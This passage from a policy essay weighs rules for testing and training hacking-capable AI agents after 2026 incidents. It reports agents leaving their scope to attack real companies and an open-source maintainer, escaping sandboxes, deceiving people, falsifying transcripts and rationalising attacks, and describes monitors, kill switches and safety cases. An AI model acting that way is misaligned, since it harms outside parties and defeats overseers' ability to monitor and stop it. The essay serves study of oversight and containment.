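Someone who opposes separate rules can cite the same guidance. Its title mentions training as well as evaluation, its definition of a control incident covers agents in use, and the agencies write that the practices may also apply to deployers, meaning organisations that put agents to work. A summary by the lawyer Frances Green in the National Law Review lists among the practices a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations or deployments. On this reading, the hazard is any highly capable agent working with little supervision, and testing is only one of the situations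 where that happens. OpenAI's experience fits this reading, because its agents began leaving each other notes during training runs, about two months before the attack.

Supporters of separate rules can reply that the agencies wrote primarily for organisations that train or evaluate agents and addressed deployers in only one sentence. The agencies also recommend at least one restriction on testing itself, that evaluators use AI systems to red-team their controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Some evidence suggests that serious incidents have occurred mainly in tests. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts, which included training, found nothing else as severe as its four incidents. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, though as an institute that runs tests, it presumably sees little of what customers' agents do.

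The objection still defeats any regime that applies to everything labelled "evaluation". A multiple-choice exam for a chatbot is an evaluation and endangers nobody, while a training run in which an agent practises hacking with real tools can be as dangerous as a test. The case would be stronger if the rules applied only when a capable agent runs with reduced safeguards and some possible route to real systems. Such rules would cover the dangerous tests and some training, but would exclude most released products because those keep their safeguards. They would govern a way of operating agents, of which testing is the main example.

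### What laboratories and human trials offer as models

Other fields already require approval for risky research before it starts. People most readily compare agent testing to biology. According to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*, security researchers have begun to call an agent's escape from a test an "AI lab leak".

US laboratories work with four biosafety levels, which the forum post *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* summarises. Level 1 is for microbes that don't cause disease in healthy adults. Level 2 is for microbes that pose a moderate risk and don't spread through the air. Level 3 is for microbes that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections. Level 4 is for microbes that spread through the air and carry a high risk of life-threatening disease with no known treatment. Each level has stricter requirements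 for equipment and working practices. The level also depends on the procedure, since growing a large culture can call for more protection than examining a patient's sample. At institutions with federal research funding, a biosafety committee has to approve many genetic engineering experiments before they begin.

Grading by hazard would also suit agent testing. It would spare harmless tests from heavy controls, and it would take account of the test procedure, which matters because the same model is far less dangerous with simulated tools than with an open internet connection. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises an article in which Ava Callegari proposes something similar. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in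 exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions.

Biologists can usually assign a level because they know what a microbe does to people. No comparable scale for models is generally accepted. The forum post suggests that whether and how fast a model can copy itself might stand in for infectiousness, but none of the incidents of 2026 depended on a model copying itself. OpenAI has its own scale, but IBTimes UK reports that in August the company could not rule out that a coming model had crossed the "critical" threshold for hacking. A model's grade also depends partly on the results of the tests whose containment it is supposed to determine. Laboratories have a similar problem with unidentified samples, which they can handle cautiously until they know more. Evaluators could do the same, though testing would take longer.

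The Common Dreams op-ed *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes grading by authority instead. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would face stricter controls than one that summarises memos. Authority is easier to observe than intelligence, and this scale would apply to products as much as to tests. But it works only if the evaluator knows what the agent can reach. Anthropic believed that its agents had no internet access, so it would have graded those tests too low. Unlike microbes, agents may also look for gaps in their containment, and the US agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes.

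Rules on human research focus on the people at risk. In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers human research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A review board must approve each study in advance unless the study is exempt. The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and, normally, that participants will give informed consent. At least one member must come from outside the institution. Studies with minimal risk can get a quicker review.

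An evaluator could adopt most of that procedure. Someone outside the test team would ask whether the test needs the internet, what it would reveal that a simulation would not, and who might get hurt. AISI has gone partway by requiring its staff to actively justify internet access. Green reports that, under the US guidance, work should start only once the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which helps when outside evaluators have only days to work.

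Consent is harder to carry over from medical research. A medical researcher knows who the participants are and can ask them, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which companies an agent will find, and so cannot ask their permission. The Common Rule protects the people a study is about, and AISI was studying the agent, so the maintainer the agent deceived would probably not count as a research subject. An evaluator could still recruit organisations that agree to be targets. For everyone else, the closest equivalent to consent is a rule against exposing them to the test. Callegari takes this position when she argues that realism does not justify experimenting on other people's systems.

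It is also unclear who would give the approval. A developer's own leadership could reasonably do so, since most review boards for human research sit inside the institutions they oversee. But those boards follow federal rules and answer to federal regulators, and AI tests have no agreed equivalent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports on an article in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise even to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents but does not license flights beforehand. In Britain, AISI has much of the necessary expertise, but it runs these tests itself and would need another body to approve them.

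## The case that ordinary security practice is enough

Some people who build hacking agents for a living see no need for a new approval body. They think the developers and evaluators neglected practices that the security industry established long ago. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a 2019 breakout. His co-founder was running a prototype agent at home when it logged in to a device with a default password. The agent then got out of the home network through a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems.

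Evan Peña of Armadin, a security start-up, told Axios about an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic hacking exercise. His team then added guardrails and rules about what the agent could do. Both men advise treating an agent like an insider threat, meaning an employee who might abuse legitimate access, by limiting its permissions and logging everything it does. They have a commercial reason to suggest that their industry can handle the problem.

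Most of the failures of 2026 look like lapses with known remedies. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), calls cutting a test off from the internet a matter of "basic control measures". IBM's Bri Kopecki says the models lacked "the right groundwork and rules". Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its agents could look for the flag, although any penetration test begins with a list of permitted targets. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its agents off the internet. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than a failure of the model's values.

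Irregular denies that any agent escaped a sandbox in its tests. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular usually checks whether a real business or website already uses the name of an invented company, but that this time it missed a little-known domain. Irregular had given the agents the target's internal addresses as well as its name, so a firewall that allowed traffic only to those addresses would have protected the real company, however the agents interpreted the name. Irregular traces the publicly reported issue to a single scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it disclosed in July, so the shared name can't explain them all.

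OpenAI's July incident is harder to explain on this view, because the agents used a previously unknown flaw. Alderson, who blogs about software, nevertheless writes that every security professional he knows would have rejected the sandbox's design in a review, though that is easy to say afterwards. His other point, that the June alert worked and the run continued anyway, doesn't depend on hindsight, and a better sandbox would not have changed the decision to continue.

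A legal analysis on the commentary site Mondaq warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong remedy. ComplexDiscovery draws a similar distinction, as does Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*.

The cases are easy to confuse. The Next Web presents Irregular's misconfiguration as what the developers' breaches had in common, and it includes the attack on Hugging Face, although that attack began in OpenAI's own research systems. A regulator relying on that account might tighten the rules for suppliers and overlook the internal service that OpenAI's agents got through. If each failure needs a different fix, the fact that they all happened during tests may be a poor reason to adopt a single set of rules.

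### The rules of a penetration test

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires someone to attack it and find its weaknesses. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out how US federal agencies should run one. Agencies still work this way. The General Services Administration, which manages services for the rest of the US government, revised its procedure in *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022).

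The owner and the test team's leader first sign a document called the rules of engagement. It authorises acts that the owner's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a machine, and names the people who will carry them out. If part of the owner's network runs on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too.

The rules list the systems that the testers may attack, normally by network address, and those they must leave alone. A company might exclude its payroll database. The rules also list forbidden actions, in wording that leaves "no room for interpretation". If testers have a question about scope during the test, they discuss it with a named contact. They need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the rules.

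The document also specifies when testing must stop and who can allow it to resume. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that after an incident the testers leave the affected systems alone until the owner has dealt with it. Throughout the test, the testers log the time, tool, command and target of each action so that the owner can distinguish their work from a real attack. They protect the data they collect and destroy it once nobody needs it. The rules also cover what happens to files the testers create on a target.

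Finally, the rules specify who will tell the organisations involved about the upcoming test and whether law enforcement must be informed. The guide barely covers notifying anyone else, presumably because the owner of every listed system has already agreed to the test.

### The same rules applied to an agent

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether a new model can steal a file from a fictional shipping company. The evaluator plans to run 300 copies of the agent over a weekend, with the cyber classifiers off. A supplier has built the company's 12-machine network. The agents need the internet only to install software.

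| Step | What the rules of engagement say | What makes the agents comply |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The developer, evaluator and supplier sign a description of the test, including which safeguards are off | The software refuses to start a run whose settings differ from the signed version |
| Targets | The agents may attack the 12 machines, listed by address | A firewall allows attack traffic only to those addresses |
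| Exclusions | Every other system is out of scope; agents may not open accounts, contact people or publish anything | A monitored gateway offers copies of approved software and nothing else |
| Stop conditions | If any traffic reaches an unlisted address, all 300 runs stop until a named manager allows them to restart | An automatic cut-off, with a person on duty all weekend |
| Evidence | The evaluator keeps every command and a record of all network traffic | The logs sit on a machine that the agents can't reach |
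| Clean-up | The evaluator cancels credentials and deletes files after each run | Each run gets a new machine, which the evaluator then destroys |
| Notice | The evaluator promptly tells any outside party that an agent has reached | Someone on the team can trace an address to its owner |

Most ordinary security procedure carries over to testing AI agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, the US agencies' October guidance recommends several of the same controls, including single-use machines and a strict allowlist (a list of the only addresses an agent may reach) behind a monitored gateway. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, stop conditions and notification with outside evaluators. A penetration tester would expect the rules for a test to cover all four.

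This engagement would have prevented Irregular's accident, since the firewall would have blocked the route to the real company. AISI's test fits less easily because the institute wanted its agents to have internet access. It did not specify how they could use the connection, which fell short of the guide's standard for forbidden acts. Read strictly, the guide would also require consent from any outside service the agents were going to use for the test. Mondaq reports that GitHub, the code-hosting site where one of AISI's agents created an account, confirmed that the agent had broken its terms.

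The notice terms would need the most rewriting, because the people who most need notice haven't signed any agreement. NIST, NSA and CISA include coordination with affected parties among their ten practices. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### Where an agent differs from a human tester

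A human tester could work from the middle column of the table with few of the controls in the last column. The tester reads the limits and knows who signed the document. Unlike an agent, the tester can also lose a career or go to prison for ignoring those limits.

A person who suspects that a target is real can also telephone the client. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also thinks the trouble Mythos 5 had registering an account would have alerted a human participant. An agent's transcript records its stated reasoning, which is more than most human testers leave behind, but evaluators can usually read it only after the damage is done.

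Penetration testing also relies on choosing the right people. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to lower the risk by using vetted and experienced testers. An evaluator can't vet a new model this way, since the point of the test is to find out what the model will do.

The number of runs also matters. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. It found incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Most of Irregular's incidents came late, often hundreds of steps into a run.

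Nobody can watch all of that, and ordinary monitoring software doesn't work well either, because it looks for signs of hacking and almost everything an agent does in a hacking test is one. Checking where the traffic is going avoids this problem because it doesn't require working out what the agent is trying to do. But it becomes much less useful once the evaluator deliberately gives the agent open internet access, as AISI did.

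### Whether another approval would have helped

People who favour ordinary practice fear that a special regime would add approvals without finding the errors that cause harm. If a review board had considered one of Anthropic's tests in the spring of 2026, the application would have said that the agents had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed it, and the board would have had no reason to doubt them. An engineer could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Evaluators who have only two or three days may also check the environment less carefully if they have to spend some of that time on an application.

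But a board could ask for the results of the connection test instead of a written assurance. The objection is strong against paper approval but weaker against a requirement to show that the controls work. Some who distrust new regimes still want firmer rules. The Next Web prefers security standards for evaluation suppliers to laws about shutting models down. David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, wants governments to adapt existing rules to agents, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. He was talking about agents that companies use in their work, so his advice applies only indirectly to tests.

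The most serious reply to this view comes from a column in SC Media, a security trade publication. The column points out that the rules of a penetration test assume the test environment behaves as both sides think it does, and that this assumption failed in 2026. The NIST guide has a place to write assumptions down, but it makes it optional for the owner's security staff to check the testers' machines before connecting them. The tester in an ordinary penetration test knows the targets are real, but an agent being tested may have no reliable way to tell whether its environment is sealed, which can determine whether the same command is harmless practice or a crime.

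The column proposes keeping a dated record of each run's environment version, actual network access, targets and safeguards. If a fault were found months later, the evaluator could then work out which runs it had affected. The author takes this idea from change management, the routine practice of recording what someone altered on a live system and who approved it. His criticism is therefore a reason not to rely on penetration-testing rules alone, but it is a weaker objection to ordinary security practice as a whole, which already includes the remedy he wants.

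US officials take a position between the two. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the October guidance as progress towards including AI incidents in existing incident response. The guidance refers to established security controls throughout, but NIST, NSA and CISA also write that the agents' autonomy and hacking ability introduce "novel considerations". According to CyberScoop, joint guidance on AI agents from May says that existing frameworks don't yet cover some of the risks unique to these systems.

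Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may change as models become stronger. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, told The Next Web that "you probably need new best practices". Neither says what the new practices would be, and existing practices would have worked for an environment that somebody left open by mistake.

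Antani's story from 2019 also complicates his own side's argument. If the industry has known for seven years that an agent will go through a badly configured firewall, the organisations that left their tests open in 2026 had ample time to learn this. They had the money and expertise to apply the remedy but didn't. Ordinary practice could have prevented most of these incidents, but nobody outside the test was responsible for making sure the evaluators followed it.

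## The case for one set of rules from training to release

Supporters of special rules for tests and defenders of ordinary security practice both focus on testing. Others argue that rules should not treat testing separately, because developers use the same agents, tools and servers to train models, test them and do their own work. The package service that OpenAI's agents got through in July also served training runs, which an inspector with authority only over evaluations could not have overseen.

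No single document argues for this view in full. OpenAI has come closest by building a scheme that covers its models from training to release, although the company has an obvious interest in rules it writes and applies itself.

### Training as a test that changes the model

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. A reinforcement-learning environment has the same parts as an evaluation: a task, a sandbox with tools, and an automatic score. A capture-the-flag exercise can serve as either.

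After a test, the evaluator records the score and the model stays the same. During training, software uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in its higher-scoring attempts. If an agent attempts a flag exercise 16 times and returns the flag in three of them, training makes the model more likely to act as it did in those three. If it got one of those flags by breaking into the machine that held the answers, training reinforces that behaviour too, unless someone notices.

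Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an unintended way to get a high score. A containment failure can harm outsiders during testing or training, but during training it can also leave the developer with a model that is more likely to break out again, including in later tests.

Training also affects how well an evaluator can supervise a test. Monitoring software looks for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore wants to hide this reasoning from the programs that score training attempts. By the time a rule that applied only to tests took effect, the model might already have learned to hide what it was doing.

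### Escapes outside evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model built to work on a task for a long time had posted publicly on GitHub. This happened during internal deployment, when a developer's own staff use a model for real work, so rules for tests would not have applied.

The clearer case came on September 20, when a research model in a training run got past a misconfigured filter that was supposed to cut it off from the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11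 days.

The September incident is good evidence that containment can fail in training much as it can in a test, but weaker evidence that training has been as dangerous to outsiders. The model gained only limited internet access, whereas the agents in the July evaluation took credentials and private data from Hugging Face. Anthropic's worst known incidents also happened in tests. Still, a developer that learned of a faulty filter during training would be foolish to wait for a test to go wrong before fixing it, and OpenAI treated training and testing as one hazard when it paused both.

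### OpenAI's stages and layers

OpenAI's earlier policy, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, focused on release. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed it. The framework required safeguards during development only at the next threshold, "Critical", where they applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. A model could therefore be good enough at hacking to require safeguards before release but not during training or testing.

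The company began to change this in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and moving alignment and security safeguards to an earlier point in development. (Alignment here means training a model to act as its developer intends.)

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out the resulting three-stage scheme. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

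| Stage | What happens | What the model may reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes | No live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for practical work | The wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, if staff allow it | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
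| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use the model | The customer's own computer, in the case of the coding agent Codex | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring |

OpenAI uses four layers of protection at all three stages: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. OpenAI changes the balance between them as a model advances. It can't yet trust the alignment of a model in training, so it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Staff can't do much useful work with a tightly sandboxed model, so at the second stage OpenAI loosens the sandbox and relies more on the model's own behaviour.

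That shift strengthens the case for a single set of rules. An agent in daily use at a developer may have more access to real systems than an agent under test, and rules that covered only tests would then focus on the agent with less access.

For the research stage, OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models (its most capable ones) without live internet access. It restricts what a model can do inside its sandbox, runs the work on virtual machines, and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models then continually try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes red-teaming agents that escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these gaps through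 its own testing than to hear about them from outsiders, but the results also explain why it no longer wants to rely on sandboxing alone.

The same monitoring now covers frontier reinforcement-learning runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex. According to Business Today, the system first checks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

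The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to find. A quick alert is also of little use if staff let the run continue, as they did in June.

In November OpenAI introduced a central stop control called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job, whether it trains a model, tests one or processes data, gets an identifier. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because researchers keep changing the code for individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safety feature.

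This is the best practical argument for common rules. A separate stop control for evaluations would need the same machinery, and it could miss a job labelled as training. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent results on how well Control Room performs, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or done so by mistake. The research process behind a cancelled job may keep running without the model, and Control Room would not have removed the package that Anthropic's agent published.

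### A written argument before each run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and describes a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. Two earlier sources also apply safety cases to training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. In August 2024, AISI defined a safety case as an argument about a particular "training or deployment context".

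*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on September 28, 2026, proposes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

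According to The Indian Express, the guidelines ask developers to clean up their training tasks and penalise models that exploit the environment. Developers would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if that recognition passes a set threshold. They would use copies of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch. They would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and an urgent alert would page someone on call and automatically pause the run.

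A much simplified safety case for one run might look like this:

1. The agent has no route to the internet. The evidence is the result of a recent attempt to reach outside addresses from within the sandbox.
2. If the agent finds a route anyway, someone will know within minutes. The evidence is a series of drills in which a test program breaks out without warning.
3. Once someone knows, they can stop the agent before it does serious harm. The evidence is the time that the stop control took in those drills.
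4. Nothing the agent made will cause trouble later. The evidence is a record of what each drill left behind and how staff removed it.

Very little in that list depends on whether the score will be used to train the model, so a reviewer could use the same form for training and testing. A reviewer would have good reason to do so, because the two share a sandbox. The requirement for evidence also matters, because it would have obliged Anthropic or Irregular to check for internet access before completing the first line.

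The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they were not yet a single set of rules. Control Room extended the requirement, and any research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, must now have an approved safety case. But the organisation that wants to proceed also approves the safety case. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, may review the decisions between stages, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If outsiders can read a safety case, it makes bad assumptions easier for them to spot.

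### AISI's view of development

AISI agrees with much of OpenAI's diagnosis in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12. It writes that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". Drawing on three years of testing models, AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as covering gaps in both training and evaluation. The National Law Review notes that the US agencies' October guidance also treats the two together.

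In 2023 the UK government treated pre-release testing as a safeguard, but its testing institute now says the risks can also arise before release.

However, AISI doesn't claim that a single set of rules would be enough, and it says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. On October 1, less than two weeks before the best-practice paper, it published a separate update on the security of its own evaluations of dangerous capabilities. An institute that tests companies' models but doesn't train them has to solve problems that rules written for developers may not cover.

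### What a single set of rules can hide

The first of those problems is the deliberate removal of safeguards. OpenAI's stages cover a model's progress towards public release, with a review at each step, but a test can remove safeguards that a model already has. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was already on sale when OpenAI entered it in the July evaluation without its usual protections. Any reviews it had passed as a product were little evidence that it was safe to run without them.

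Suppose, for illustration, that each of four layers would miss one dangerous action in ten, and that the layers fail independently. One dangerous action in 10,000 would get past all four. If an evaluator switches off the safeguards that block actions, the figure rises to one in 1,000. If the test is also meant to provoke the model into misbehaving, the evaluator can't count on alignment either, and the figure rises to one in 100. The real risk is probably higher, because layers don't fail independently. An agent that can escape a sandbox may also be good at deceiving a monitor, and some of the agents in the July incident falsified parts of their transcripts.

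OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This could work for tests, but only if someone repeats the assessment whenever an evaluator removes a protection. A single approval for "research" could easily hide the difference between a sealed training run with every monitor working and a hacking test with half the protections off.

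The second problem is that many tests run on computers the developer doesn't own. OpenAI's sandboxes and Control Room protect its own research infrastructure, not Irregular's or AISI's. A developer's internal rules don't bind an outside evaluator unless a contract or a law extends them. OpenAI seems to accept that outside tests need extra measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company promised to give external testers guidance and security measures for evaluating Astra's riskier abilities.

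OpenAI is also bringing in outside evaluators, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developer, whether tests can provoke them into it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

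Apollo's questions are a good reason to look at the whole life of a model, since evidence from training alone or tests alone would leave some of them unanswered. But the assessors may see too little to answer them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use, so they won't show whether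 an outside firm's test environment is sealed.

Supporters of common rules could address both problems by requiring a new safety case whenever anyone removes a safeguard or moves a model onto another organisation's servers. Most hacking tests would trigger that requirement, as would a training run with its monitors switched off, whatever the developer called it.

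## Whether the agent or the test set-up is to blame

Anyone writing a safety case for a hacking test has to decide how far to rely on the agent's own restraint. If mistakes in the set-up explain the harm done in 2026, it is enough to correct them, and evaluators can give the next agent much the same freedom. If agents leave their scope even when the set-up is sound, a test needs limits that hold whatever the agent does. If training taught the agents to leave their scope, the case for one set of rules from training to release is stronger.

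Both explanations can be true. The harm required both an agent that looked beyond its assigned targets and a test environment with an open internet connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents, but it still concludes that its models were misaligned. Dividing the blame into percentages therefore makes little sense, but investigators can measure how an agent's behaviour changes when they alter only one feature of its situation.

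### AISI's four factors

In its August report, AISI named four things that contributed to its incident: the agent's persistence, a hard task whose prompt sometimes wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of any instruction to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

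AISI was responsible for three of the four factors, and the agent only for its persistence. This is consistent with the view that ordinary good practice would have been enough. But some agents went out of scope even when their instructions were correct, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Those runs don't rule out the other two set-up faults, since they had the same open connection and missing prohibition. They are also weak evidence about the prompt. Only ten runs went wrong, so sorting them by prompt leaves very few in each group. And because later agents reused what an earlier one left behind, an agent with a correct prompt could have picked up a plan from one with a faulty prompt.

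The other five models are better evidence that the agent mattered, because AISI reported no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs under the same open conditions. They may have been more careful than Mythos 5, or just less able to think of an attack and carry it out. AISI had some warning that agents would look for illegitimate routes. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study from July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that found cheating in all of the institute's hacking evaluations.

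### Replaying the worst run

On October 23 AISI published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had attacked the open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcript of that run and changed the information the model had.

The team generated a summary of the kind that lets an agent continue a long task, taken from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone. When the model continued, a simulator with no internet access generated a plausible fake response to each command. Each continuation lasted up to 50 turns, and the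 team ran 25 at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every sample, where "continuing" means either preparing or attempting an attack. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

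AISI finds it concerning that the model attacked in three samples despite being forbidden to, but the other 22 samples matter just as much. Telling the model that its target was real had no effect on how often it attacked, while forbidding the attack cut the rate from 25 in 25 to three in 25. Leaving out the prohibition in July was therefore probably a serious mistake. Evaluators still need a barrier as well, because with so few samples the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and an evaluator who runs hundreds of agents should expect some of them to ignore the prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues note that evaluators would often put such an instruction in the original prompt instead of a summary, and it might work better there.

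To see how Mythos 5 justified itself, the researchers also asked it whether the maintainer was real. They found 15 types of argument in its answers that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 34%, it argued circularly that a well-designed exercise must have a reliable way in, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial.

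All of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models produced fewer of them, so Mythos 5 did not simply lack the ability to reason better. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whichever conclusion lets the model carry on with its task. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic examined its training runs and found examples of biased reasoning, but no increase over the course of training. It identified no single root cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem.

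### The same situation with a different model

If the set-up were the whole cause, any capable model in Mythos 5's place should behave much as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day as AISI's investigation, tested this with its own replays. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

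In AISI's replays, Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. All except Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But a model that takes over in the middle of an attack is following a plan it didn't make and might never have made itself.

The researchers therefore also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which each model worked from a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they looked in its reasoning for why.

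| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
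| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The spread from 0% to 60% is strong evidence that the choice of model matters. The scores alone can mislead, though. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more room.

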